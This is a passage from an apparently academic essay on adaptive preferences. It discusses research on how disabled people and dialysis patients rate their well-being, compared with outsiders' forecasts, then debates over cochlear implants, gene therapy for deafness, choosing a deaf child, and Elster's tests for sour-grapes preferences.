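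Only about half of Bruno's happy respondents wanted resuscitation if their hearts stopped, which makes their reports of happiness harder to interpret. Some may have been less happy than they said. But a person can enjoy her life and still not want to risk surviving with more brain damage. Of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, four wanted it.

### The moods of dialysis patients

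In these studies, people summed up their lives for a researcher, so anyone who wanted to seem cheerful could do so. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid this by recording moods as they happened. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, most of whom needed about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random times during the day, and they rated their mood just before each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their moods beforehand, recalled them afterwards, and imagined how they would feel in other circumstances.

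| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week, beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' moods were slightly lower than those of the healthy people, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of this size could have missed a small real difference, but hardly one as large as the healthy people expected. They thought dialysis would make their average mood negative, at −0.38, but the patients' average was positive and more than a full point higher.

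The patients also don't seem to have exaggerated. They remembered their week accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it had been. This may explain a little of the paradox, because people who underrate their own lives may underrate other people's too.

The patients also seem to have been mistaken. They thought that if they had never had kidney disease, their average mood would have been 1.16, far above the 0.83 of people who had never had it. Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients didn't realize how far they had adapted. If so, both groups overestimated how much kidney disease affected people's moods. This makes it harder to suspect that contented patients are in denial about what they have lost, because these patients overestimated their loss.

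Healthy people may also have reasons other than mood for dreading dialysis. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that people care about meaning, achievement and identity too. A sailor who would be in a good mood on dialysis might still be sorry that he could never again spend a month at sea.

### Following people before and after

Panel surveys interview the same people every year, so they can show how people felt before they became disabled, which a comparison of disabled and non-disabled people can't. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British survey in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became too disabled to work. On average, these people rated their lives at about 4.8 in the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened, and 4.1 two years later, when they had regained a little over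 a third of what they lost.

Oswald and Powdthavee then analysed a larger sample, allowing for income, age and other differences. They classed disabled people as severely disabled if they were unable to do one or more everyday tasks, such as climbing stairs or dressing, and as moderately disabled otherwise. Moderate disability lowered satisfaction by 0.41 points at first and by 0.20 points after three years, so people regained about half the loss. Severe disability lowered it by 0.60 points at first and by 0.41 points after three years, so they regained about a third.

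The psychologist Richard Lucas had concluded in 2007, from the same British survey and a German one, that people hardly adapt to disability. In the larger of his two studies, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after.

The disagreement probably results from how the two analyses compare people. Oswald and Powdthavee preferred a fixed-effects method, which compares each person's ratings only with that person's ratings at other times. Lucas's method was closer to random effects, which also compares different people. Suppose George has been disabled for three years and rates his life at 4, while Harry has never been disabled and rates his at 5. In a random-effects analysis, part of that difference would count as the effect of George's disability. But George may have been less satisfied than Harry before he became disabled. In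 the British survey, people who later became disabled were already less satisfied than average.

When Oswald and Powdthavee used random effects on their own data, the adaptation disappeared. The loss from severe disability was 0.96 points at first and 1.06 after three years. They can't be certain that the choice of method explains the whole disagreement with Lucas, but fixed effects seems the better method, since we want to know what disability did to the people who became disabled.

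Even on their figures, people were still less satisfied after three years than before. Some of this lasting loss may have come from having no job rather than from the disability itself. Everyone they counted as disabled was unable to work, and Oswald and Powdthavee mention evidence that people don't adapt to unemployment. A 2026 study of disabled older Koreans living alone, *Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities*, is consistent with this. Those who had jobs were more satisfied with their lives, and those who were short of money or rarely saw people close to them were less satisfied. But the researchers surveyed people only once, and satisfied people may find it easier to get work. Barnes could accept all these findings.

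Later researchers have mostly found partial recovery too. One exception is *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011), which found that working-age German men eventually recovered their life satisfaction. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and self-rated health both fell sharply and then partly recovered, with life satisfaction recovering more.

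In *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who developed difficulty with a basic daily activity, such as washing or getting dressed. On average, people whose difficulty was short-lived returned to their earlier level of well-being, while those whose difficulty lasted regained much less of it. A researcher who combined the two groups might conclude that people adapt to disability, when many of them were no longer disabled.

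Many people with lasting disabilities therefore seem to remain somewhat less satisfied than they were before becoming disabled. *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison*, a Chinese study from 2024, likewise found that people with spinal cord injuries were less satisfied than healthy people, and that the most common answer was "slightly dissatisfied". The study interprets this as a sign of adaptation, which seems generous. But slight dissatisfaction may still be much better than outsiders expect.

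### What outsiders leave out

Healthy people are bad at predicting how they would feel on dialysis or in a wheelchair. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and there are several explanations for the errors.

Outsiders may think only about what a disability would change. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman (1998) asked students in California and the Midwest to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of someone like them living in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. The question made them think of the weather, and they neglected friends, exams and everything else that is much the same in both places. Similarly, someone who imagines going blind may forget that blind people still have breakfast with their families and argue about politics.

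The physician Peter Ubel, one of Riis's co-authors, tested whether focusing too narrowly explains the disability paradox. He and his colleagues asked healthy people to think about many different parts of life before rating a disability. If a narrow focus had been lowering their ratings, this should have raised them, but it didn't. Riis and colleagues therefore consider this explanation less plausible for disability than people's failure to foresee that they would adapt.

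People may also overlook how well they cope. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) proposed that people have a "psychological immune system" that helps them come to terms with bad events, and that they don't notice it working. In one experiment, every applicant for an attractive job was rejected, either by a single judge who had asked questions with little relevance to the job or by a panel that had asked relevant ones, which made its verdict harder to explain away. The applicants had expected rejection to hurt equally in either case, but ten minutes afterwards, those rejected by the single judge felt better than the others. They had an excuse, and they hadn't foreseen how much it would help.

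Ubel found something similar when he asked people about disability, though missing out on a job is very different from becoming paralysed. Healthy people gave life with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) higher ratings after thinking about an upsetting event in their own past and how their feelings about it had changed. This is the best evidence that outsiders' forecasts can be corrected, although the exercise also gives participants a hint of the answer the experimenter hopes for.

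A third possibility is that people who try to imagine being disabled imagine becoming disabled instead. Kahneman's student Beruria Cohn asked people how much of the time someone with paraplegia is in a bad mood. When the accident had happened a month ago, people who knew someone with paraplegia said 75 percent and people who didn't said 70 percent. When it had happened a year ago, those who knew someone said 41 percent, but the others still said 68 percent. The two groups gave similar answers for the first month, so the later gap arose because people who didn't know anyone with paraplegia failed to allow for time, not because they were gloomier about paralysis in general.

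Asking people to imagine a later point in an illness doesn't seem to be enough to correct this. Riis and colleagues told nearly all the healthy participants to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year, and those participants still expected to be miserable.

### Whether patients use the scale differently

If patients' standards have changed, their ratings may be misleading, even though outsiders' forecasts are wrong too. Researchers call such changes response shift, and *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes three kinds. The teacher who lost the use of his legs has recalibrated the scale if he now gives 9 out of 10 to the sort of day he used to give 7. He has changed his priorities if he has always valued both adventure and friendship but now gives friendship more weight. He has changed his idea of a good life if he used to think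 it had to be independent and no longer does.

Recalibration would change how to read the dialysis study. If the patients now called a mood "very pleasant" that they would once have called only slightly pleasant, their average of 0.70 would represent less happiness than the same average among healthy people. Their estimate of 1.16 for a life without kidney disease might then be right on their own scale, and they would know what they had lost.

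Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it. In other research they found that patients and healthy people disagreed more, not less, when the points on the scale had clear definitions, and that the disagreement persisted on scales that people can't recalibrate. In Stockel's study, life satisfaction recovered more than people's ratings of their own health. Someone who had lowered her standards in general should have become more positive about both. This is some evidence against a general lowering of standards, though people might lower their standards for life and not for health.

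Other attempts to deal with recalibration are less convincing. Oswald and Powdthavee argue that disabled people can't have fundamentally changed how they use the scale, since they still report lower satisfaction years later. But this rules out only a complete change, and a partial one could account for some of the recovery in reported satisfaction. They also found a recovery on the General Health Questionnaire, which measures psychological distress. But it asks people to compare their symptoms with what is usual for them, so a man who has slept badly for three years can truthfully answer that he is sleeping no worse than usual.

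Bruno and colleagues used each patient's own best and worst periods as the ends of the scale, partly to discourage patients from comparing themselves with one another. The answers therefore depend on memory. Paralysed people may remember their past as happier than it was, and if locked-in patients did the same, their present lives would have looked worse by comparison.

Shakespeare describes two changes that don't depend on how people use a rating scale. The first is that paralysed people find other ways of doing things, such as wheeling to places instead of walking. This makes their lives better, and there is no reason to discount it. The second is a gradual change in expectations, as when someone who used to be satisfied only by a ten-mile walk becomes content with half a mile. This is closer to what worried Elster.

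But skills can't be the whole explanation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that leaves people passing waste into a bag. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those who might later have theirs reversed did not. Both groups had to learn to manage the bag, so their skills probably don't explain the difference. The patients with permanent colostomies had more reason to accept their condition, much as participants in Laurin's experiments accepted a restriction only when it was certain. This looks a little like the fox deciding the grapes were sour. But unhappiness didn't make the other patients see the colostomy more clearly, and they may have been putting their lives on hold while they waited for a reversal.

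### When people come to want different things

Neither side is necessarily mistaken if the disabled person's goals have changed. Suppose a teacher cared most about climbing before his accident, and predicted that he would rate life in a wheelchair 6 out of 10. Twenty years later he cares most about his choir and rates his life 9. His prediction was badly wrong if it was about how satisfied he would be by then, but it may have been about right if it was about how much he would keep of what he valued at the time. Surveys rarely make clear which of these questions people should answer.

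| Proposed cause of the gap | Who is mistaken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders think only about what would change | Outsiders | Weak for disability, since Ubel's exercise didn't raise ratings |
| Outsiders overlook how well people cope | Outsiders | Fairly good, since thinking about coping raised ratings |
| Outsiders imagine the first weeks | Outsiders | Cohn's survey supports it |
| Patients forget their bad moments | Patients | Dialysis patients remembered their moods accurately |
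| Patients use the scale differently | Neither, but the ratings aren't comparable | Possible, but the gap persists on stricter scales |
| Patients learn new skills | Outsiders, if they didn't allow for it | Plausible, but doesn't explain the colostomy patients |
| Patients come to want different things | Outsiders about future satisfaction, otherwise neither | Plausible, but hard to measure |

Several of these causes probably operate together, and they have different implications for a person who has just become disabled. Bruno and colleagues propose that when someone newly locked in asks to die, doctors should respond with sympathy but ask the person to wait, since well-being may take up to a year to settle. This is good advice if the patient is misjudging how she will feel. It is less clearly good if she predicts correctly that she will be content, but only because she will have stopped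 caring about things that matter to her now. She might reasonably reply that she doesn't want to become that person. A doctor could still point out that most people change what they care about over a lifetime, and few regret it.

*Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes how people feel from moment to moment from how they judge their lives as a whole. Changed standards mainly affect the overall judgment. If a patient enjoys most of her day, it seems reasonable to call her quality of life at least acceptable, even if her family, going by the values she held before her injury, would disagree.

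### Whose valuations health services should use

Health economists can value a state of health by asking patients or members of the public how many years of life they would give up to be healthy, a method called the time trade-off. Someone who would accept six healthy years in place of ten years on dialysis values dialysis at 0.6. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39.

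As with the teacher's paralysis, using patients' ratings favours extending life over curing the condition. Suppose a year of dialysis costs £30,000 (an invented figure) and the patient would otherwise die. Dividing that cost by the value of a year on dialysis gives about £54,000 per quality-adjusted life year on the patients' rating and £77,000 on the public's. A transplant that restores full health and frees someone from dialysis for ten years gains 4.4 quality-adjusted years on the patients' rating and 6.1 on the public's.

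Defenders of patient valuations can say that patients know what they are rating. Healthy people's forecasts were wrong by more than a point on Riis's five-point mood scale, and it would be strange to plan a health service around such a large mistake. Riis and colleagues add that officials who don't know about adaptation may spend money on programmes that do little for well-being and neglect others that prevent real misery. They suggest that attention to mood could change the priority given to paraplegia compared with depression.

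The usual argument for public valuations is that taxpayers fund the service and are in effect buying insurance before they know what illnesses they will have. Patients' ratings also leave out what the patients went through to adapt, which is why Stolk and van Nooten want that process to be visible. But people choose insurance badly if they misjudge what they are insuring against, so the insurance argument is much stronger for an informed public than for the one economists usually survey.

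Most national agencies that use quality-adjusted life years rely on the public to value health states. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, generally has patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire and uses the general public's values for each description. Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits has instead preferred values from people living in the health state being valued.

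The English arrangement doesn't completely remove the effects of adaptation. For example, patients report on the questionnaire whether they have trouble with their usual activities. The teacher's usual activities used to include climbing and now include singing, so he may report no trouble.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, distinguish decision utility, the value that people's choices place on an outcome, from experience utility, how people feel once they have it. Choices can rest on bad forecasts, but feelings can fail to reflect losses that people care about and have got used to. They therefore think that policy has to draw on both. A health service could do this by showing the public how patients rate their lives and how those ratings change over time, and then asking the public for their own valuations. The public might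 still give a lower value than the patients, but that value would be harder to dismiss as a failure of imagination.

Courts face a similar choice when they compensate people for injuries. Oswald and Powdthavee propose that a judge who wants to restore a claimant's well-being should account for adaptation. In their model, well-being depends on income and health, and disability subtracts an amount *D* that shrinks over time. Suppose a woman earned £30,000 a year before her injury and now receives £10,000 a year in benefits, and her well-being from income is proportional to its logarithm. The yearly award *c* that restores her well-being satisfies ln(30,000) = ln(10,000 + *c*) − *D*. If *D* is 0.5 at first, she needs about £39,500 a year. If she adapts and *D* falls to 0.25, she needs about £28,500, and if *D* falls to zero, she still needs £20,000 to replace her lost income.

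This is a sensible way to calculate an award if the purpose is to restore her well-being. But many people think a negligent driver owes her something for taking away the use of her legs, whether or not she has learned to be happy without it. The proposal would also give less to claimants known to have coped well, which might discourage them from telling a court that they had.

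## Deafness, cochlear implants and choices made for children

The dialysis patients and the paralysed teacher had preferences before their lives changed, and doctors could ask about them, but a baby born deaf has no view about hearing. Her parents usually have to decide in her first year or two whether she should have a cochlear implant, an electronic device that provides a form of hearing, and whether the family will learn to sign. More than 90 percent of deaf children in Britain have hearing parents. According to the British Deaf Association, these parents know nothing of sign language or Deaf history.

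### Deaf culture and the loss of hearing

"Deaf" with a capital D usually refers to a community of signers. Middleton, Emery and colleagues write in *Deaf Community and Genetics* (2013) that members of this community typically see deafness as a strong part of their identity and don't want a cure.

Deaf people's languages are the best evidence that they are a linguistic minority. In 1960 the linguist William Stokoe showed that signers of American Sign Language make signs by combining a limited set of handshapes, locations and movements, much as speakers make words from a limited set of sounds. Sign languages also have their own grammars. British and American signers can't easily understand each other, even though hearing people in the two countries share a language.

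Deaf children often learned sign languages from one another at residential schools. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan voted to remove signing from deaf education, and teachers punished British children for using it. The children kept signing. In 2022 Parliament recognized British Sign Language in law.

Most minorities pass on their culture from parent to child. Some Deaf families have done this for generations, but most deaf children join the Deaf community at school or later, if at all. This weakens the objection that implants take away a child's culture, because a deaf baby with hearing parents has no Deaf culture to lose yet. An implant may still make her less likely to join the Deaf community later.

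The 2026 paper *Generation of marmoset monkeys with a non-mosaic disruption of the OTOF gene* gives the medical version of the opposing view, that hearing impairment "substantially reduces the quality of life". Outsiders have often guessed wrong about this. But someone could accept that Deaf people live as well as anyone else and still call deafness an impairment, because a deaf person lacks one of the senses. Similarly, coal miners built close communities with their own songs and loyalties, but coal dust still harmed their lungs. A Deaf critic could reply that mining villages didn't depend on lung disease, whereas sign languages would probably die out if everybody could hear.

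Deaf people can be both a linguistic minority and disabled, and the World Federation of the Deaf (2018) considers them both. On the American island of Martha's Vineyard, where hereditary deafness was common in the nineteenth century, many hearing people signed and deaf islanders took a full part in local life, though they still couldn't hear a shout from behind. Their experience suggests that much of the disadvantage of being deaf comes from living among people who don't sign, but parents in a modern city can't expect their neighbours to learn.

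### What an implant provides

A cochlear implant has a microphone and processor, worn outside the head, and electrodes that a surgeon places in the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear. The electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve directly, bypassing damaged cells. Over a million people have received one. According to the review *Treating Hearing Loss*, users generally understand speech well in quiet but have difficulty perceiving pitch and hearing in noisy places, because there are few electrodes and their current spreads. Nearly 20 percent of patients get unsatisfactory results, for reasons that remain unclear.

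How much an implant helps depends heavily on age. Someone who goes deaf at forty can use her memory of speech to fill in what the implant leaves out, while a child born deaf has to learn what sounds mean. John Niparko and colleagues followed 188 children for three years after they received implants, and reported in 2010 that the younger the children were at surgery, the faster their spoken language improved. On average, the children with implants still hadn't caught up with hearing children of the same age. Spoken language also improved faster in children whose parents interacted with them more skilfully or had higher incomes.

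### Whether signing helps or hinders

Children learn a first language most easily in their early years. A child who gets neither clear speech nor fluent signing then may never become fully fluent in any language, which researchers call language deprivation. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* cites an estimate that this happens to "perhaps as many as 70%" of deaf children. The estimate is evidently rough and must depend on how researchers distinguish deprivation from delay.

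Some clinicians advise parents not to sign, in case it distracts the child from listening. Ann Geers and colleagues published the best-known study supporting this advice in 2017. It covered 97 children with implants. Over 70 percent of those whose families had not signed eventually reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39 percent of those whose families had signed for at least three years. But parents may keep signing because their child is struggling with speech. Critics also objected that the study didn't separate families who used ASL from families who added some signs to spoken English.

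Naomi Caselli and colleagues found in 2021 that deaf children with hearing parents learned ASL vocabulary at the normal rate for their age if they began by six months. This suggests that parents who are still learning to sign can sign well enough to support their children's vocabulary growth, though families who start so early are probably unusually committed.

No randomized trial has settled the question. Parents can't know in advance whether an implant will work well for their baby, and by the time they find out, she may have lost some of her best years for learning a language. Learning to sign from the start reduces that risk. Serious harm to her speech would outweigh this benefit, but the evidence for such harm is weak. The British Deaf Association wants deaf children to have both signed and spoken language.

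### How the National Association of the Deaf changed its position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cochlear implant for children aged two to seventeen in 1990, after the manufacturer reported on 200 children. The National Association of the Deaf deplored the decision in *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991). It said there was no evidence that implants materially helped children who were deaf from an early age. It also complained that the FDA had formally consulted surgeons, manufacturers and parents but no deaf organizations. Its most fundamental objection was that society should not change a child biologically so that she belongs to the majority, even if this would make her life easier.

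The association added that deaf adults who could have implants overwhelmingly declined them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adult who has never heard usually gets much less from an implant than a young child does. These adults also already had a language and a way of life that didn't depend on hearing.

In 2000 the association adopted a new position, which CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001) reproduces. The association now respected parents' informed choice to use implants, but it still said that an implanted child is deaf, that parents had reasonable grounds to decline, and that they should meet successful deaf adults before deciding. It wanted children to learn sign language with or without an implant.

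Better implants probably explain part of the change. Karen Kirk, another speaker at the CDC meeting, said that the first children to receive implants were usually over five and could understand very little speech by listening alone. By 2001 the devices were much better and children could receive them at twelve months. The association's scientific objection was therefore out of date, but its objection to moving children out of a minority had never depended on how well implants worked.

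### Gene therapy for OTOF deafness

That objection returned when doctors began to restore natural hearing. People with two faulty copies of the gene OTOF can't make otoferlin, a protein that cells in the inner ear need to pass signals to the auditory nerve. The cells are often intact. A surgeon injects the cochlea with harmless viruses that carry a working copy of the gene, and the cells start making the protein. Faults in OTOF cause 2 to 8 percent of inherited deafness that occurs without other symptoms, and affect about 50 babies a year in the United States.

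The FDA approved the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, Regeneron's Otarmeni, in April 2026. The trial enrolled 24 children aged ten months to sixteen years, and 16 of the 20 whom researchers could assess responded. To count as a success, a child had to hear sounds of 70 decibels or quieter after 24 weeks (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). Conversation is usually around 60 decibels, so a child who only just met this target might still need a hearing aid. But 5 of the 12 children followed for at least eleven months had essentially normal hearing, according to *FDA approves first gene therapy for inherited deafness* (Tirrell, 2026).

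A larger trial in China treated 42 people aged from infancy to 32. According to *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, 38 of them recovered some hearing. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* reports that follow-up lasted up to two and a half years and that two of the three adults improved, though less than younger participants did.

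Regeneron's trial had no untreated control group. This matters little for hearing, since people with OTOF deafness don't normally recover by themselves, but it matters more for language. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children*, point out that the benefits of early implants are well established, while the long-term effects of gene therapy on speech and language are not. The FDA may make continued approval depend on evidence that the improvement in hearing lasts and helps children's speech and quality of life.

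Parents may have to choose between the two treatments, because the approval excludes any ear that already has an implant. Implants damage the inner ear, so the therapy is unlikely to work there, according to Live Science's *'A landmark moment for the field'*. Selvasingh and Shinn (2026) report in *Restoration, Not Bypass* that fewer than 30 percent of deaf children get genetic testing after newborn screening, and that the median delay before those children see a specialist exceeds two years. Some children could therefore receive an implant before anyone learns that gene therapy was possible, while others could lose time for learning language as they wait for a test.

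Companies are also working on more common causes of deafness. Sensorion ended its OTOF programme in June 2026 (Jensen, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*, 2026). France has since authorized the company's trial of a treatment for deafness caused by the gene GJB2. Sensorion hopes to treat the first patient in early 2027, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026).

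Deaf organizations have responded differently. The National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026) accepts gene therapy for life-threatening conditions but firmly opposes using it to alter hearing status. A group at Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students in Washington, wrote the day after the approval that some Deaf families might want the treatment, others might grieve, and both responses were legitimate. In Britain, the National Deaf Children's Society's *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024) recognizes families' right to use such treatments. The British Deaf Association wanted a detailed discussion, with Deaf people at its centre, before widespread use.

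Some of this opposition comes from the fear that genetic technology will shrink the Deaf community, a fear discussed in *Whose Deaf Genes Are They Anyway* (2010). Treating OTOF deafness would have little effect because it is so rare, but a successful treatment for GJB2 deafness could have a large one. The remaining deaf children would have fewer people to sign with and perhaps fewer schools. This would be a real loss, but parents may reasonably think they owe more to their own daughter than to future signers.

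### Choosing a deaf child

Some parents have wanted a deaf child. Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a Deaf couple in Maryland, planned to use donor insemination. Sperm banks excluded donors who were born deaf, so the couple asked a deaf friend whose family had been deaf for five generations. Duchesneau gave birth to a deaf son, Gauvin, in 2001. The couple already had a deaf daughter by the same donor. They said they would have loved a hearing child too, but thought they could be better parents to a deaf one.

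The story caused an outcry when the *Washington Post* published it in 2002. Many critics assumed that the couple had harmed Gauvin, but it is hard to say how. With a different donor, they would have had a different child, and Gauvin would not have existed. If his life is worth living, his parents' choice doesn't seem to have made him worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Savulescu, who thinks deafness is a disadvantage, accepted this reasoning and argued that couples should be free to choose a deaf child. He also thinks parents have a moral reason to choose, of the children they could have, the one whose life is likely to go best. This principle doesn't depend on anyone being harmed, so it avoids the non-identity problem. But it counts against choosing a deaf child only if deaf people's lives tend to go worse, which Barnes and many Deaf people deny.

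The United Kingdom restricted such choices in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. A clinic may not prefer an embryo or donor known to carry an abnormality with a significant risk of serious disability or illness over one with no such known abnormality. If every available embryo carries the abnormality, the clinic may still use one. The government's notes on the bill originally cited the selection of deaf donors abroad as an example of what the rule would prevent. Deaf campaigners protested, and the government removed the reference. The British Deaf Association says Deaf people won the argument, but the rule still became law. Whether it applies to deafness depends on whether deafness counts as a serious disability.

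The law lets a couple reject an embryo for being deaf but may forbid them to choose it for that reason, and deaf campaigners understandably heard this as a judgment on their own lives. The rule is hard to justify as protection for the child, since a clinic that follows it brings a different child into existence. The government could instead defend it by saying that it prefers healthier children to be born.

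An implant is different because the same child exists whatever her parents decide. She can complain that they withheld it if hearing would have made her life better, or that they chose it if the surgery went badly. Duchesneau and McCullough also made a choice of this kind. Doctors found that Gauvin had a little hearing in one ear, but his parents decided against a hearing aid, saying he could have one later if he wanted. They can't defend that decision by appealing to the non-identity problem.

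### Keeping the child's future open

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. In his view, some choices belong to the adult the child will become, so parents shouldn't close them off before she can make them. In 1997 Dena Davis applied this to deafness, arguing that parents who deliberately have a deaf child wrongly narrow that child's later choice of work, partner and community.

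The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to adults choosing implants for themselves, and focuses its concern on young children. But waiting until a child can decide for herself limits her options, because a woman who first gets an implant at eighteen will probably never understand speech as well as if she had received it at one. An adult who was implanted as a child can switch her processor off, but the surgery may have destroyed any natural hearing she had, and if her parents never signed, she can't go back and learn ASL as a first language.

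The open-future argument therefore supports early signing as much as an early implant. A child with both has a good chance of being able to live among Deaf people or hearing people, or to move between them. Providing both seems the best general advice for parents who can do so, but no upbringing keeps every option open. Hours of speech therapy leave less time for other things, and a child whose classmates all speak may sign well and still feel like a visitor among Deaf people. Parents who want to keep their child's options open must still judge which ones matter most.

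### What the grown child will say

Parents deciding whether their deaf daughter should get a cochlear implant can't settle the question by predicting what she will think as an adult, because she will probably approve of whichever choice they make. Suppose Noor is born deaf. If she gets an implant and grows up speaking, she will probably be glad at twenty-five, because her friendships and work will depend on speech. If she grows up signing without an implant, she will probably be glad of that for similar reasons.

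This resembles Holton's extreme case, in which the fox comes to prefer whatever policy he gets. But the fox originally wanted grapes, while Noor has no earlier preference that her parents could satisfy or go against. She couldn't have formed a settled one without growing up in some particular way.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discussed parents of a deaf baby who reason that they will be glad if they leave him deaf. She accepts that they may be right, and that their gladness may be reasonable, since they will love the person he has become. But it doesn't follow that they should leave him deaf, because they could also have loved the person he would have become with hearing. The same reply applies to hearing parents who are sure that their daughter will thank them for her implant. Similarly, Amy's love of tennis doesn't excuse the parents who forced her to practise.

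Later endorsement could still be useful evidence if it were much more common after one choice than after the other. If 90 percent of adults with each upbringing approved of it, their approval would not favour either choice. But people usually approve of whatever made them who they are, so if 95 percent of one group approved and only 60 percent of the other, parents would have reason to worry about the second upbringing. They would still need to know what the adults who disapproved regretted. A deaf man who had no fluent language until he was seven might wish he had been able to hear, even though learning to sign from birth would have prevented most of the harm.

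Noor's parents can do better by considering what she would value whether she grew up hearing or deaf. Either way, she would want to be fluent in a language by the time she started school and to talk easily with her family. These are strong reasons for signing early and, if her parents are hearing, also reasons for an implant. They don't show how much hearing is worth in itself. Noor's view of that might depend on how she grew up, and she would have lived only one of the two lives.

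## Whether restoring the missing option separates adaptation from learning

Noor can live only one of her two possible lives, but some people do gain an option they had lacked. A clinic may open near the labourer's village, or a surgeon may reverse an earlier operation. The option-restoration test is whether a preference would persist if the missing option became available and the person knew about it. The labourer's preference looks less like sour grapes if she still goes untreated when there is a clinic down the road and she knows what it offers, and more like sour grapes if she becomes a regular patient.

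Elster proposed three tests of this general kind. The simplest is to see whether a change of preference reverses when the circumstances do.

### The farm worker who moves to the city

Elster took his farm worker from Sen, who was writing about employment policy. Suppose the worker turns down a factory job in the city that pays £20 a week more (an invented figure). An economist would normally conclude that living on the farm rather than in the city is worth at least £20 a week to him, and that moving him would make him worse off. Sen warned, in a passage Elster quotes in Sen and Williams, that "an initial reluctance to move does not imply a perpetual dislike". If the worker would soon prefer the city, his refusal of the extra £20 mainly reflects where he has been living.

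Elster thinks it matters why someone who leaves a farm would come to prefer his new life. A preference based on learning should survive a return to the farm, while one based only on habit should not.

Addictions are one exception, and Elster admits another in the opposite direction. Learning can be reversed if the person learns still more about the alternatives, or in some other way. For example, the worker might forget what he liked about the city.

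Elster also suggests that a government could let people try new alternatives without committing themselves. The farm worker might take a factory job for six months and keep the right to return to his land, which would give him a better basis for choosing. But to find out whether he had learned from the factory job or got used to it, someone would have to ask him again after a good while back on the farm.

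### Wanting something one could refuse

Elster's next test is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay at home, is free to do so, and knows that she is also free to take a job, he concludes that necessity can't have shaped her desire. He rules out only necessity, since the desire may still result from "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms".

Even this conclusion seems too strong. Brandt's wealthy saver knows that he is free to buy fresh bread, but he still wants to save because he had to decades ago, when he was poor. Elster's inference works only if people's wants respond fairly soon to their new freedom.

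Elster's test is also easier for some people to pass than for others. A woman who can walk and likes walking could use a wheelchair if she preferred to, so she passes. The paralysed teacher can't show that he would turn down walking, because nobody can offer it to him. Yet the woman has probably never spent a week in a wheelchair, and her preference may be much less informed than his. Anyone who used the test to decide whom to believe would trust non-disabled people more without any evidence that their judgment is better.

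Elster mentions another kind of evidence the teacher could offer. If a person wants many things she can't have, her wants probably haven't shrunk to fit her options in general. This gives us some reason, though a weaker one, to trust even the wants for which she had no alternative. If the teacher is furious about stations without lifts and wants a promotion he is unlikely to get, he has evidently not trained himself to want only what is available. Similarly, a labourer who demands a road and higher wages but not a clinic may have a reason for leaving out the clinic. Elster is more suspicious of someone whose favourite thing of all is within reach.

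### Strict preferences that reverse

Elster also compares people's rankings before and after their options change. Write *x* ≻₁ *y* if a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she has one feasible set, and *x* ≻₂ *y* if she does so when she has another. Elster tentatively suggests that, if her preferences are autonomous, there should be no *x* and *y* for which

*x* ≻₁ *y* and *y* ≻₂ *x*.

A person who adapts to losing an option may become indifferent between things she used to rank, since she doesn't need to make fine distinctions among things she can't have. She may also start to rank things she used to consider equal. But a fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to change his mind about whether raspberries are better than strawberries.

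Elster imagines a free man who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he can only be a prisoner or a guard. He now ranks being a guard first, being a civilian second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

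This condition doesn't separate adaptation from learning, because people who learn also reverse their preferences. In another of Elster's examples, a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer the most mechanized kinds of farming, which he used to rank lowest. He may have adapted to machines, or he may have discovered in the factory that they spare his back. Elster intended the condition to distinguish planned preferences from adaptive ones, and it seems more useful for that. *Three analyses of sour grapes* compares three models of adaptive preferences and discusses the wider difficulty of relating a person's decisions in different situations.

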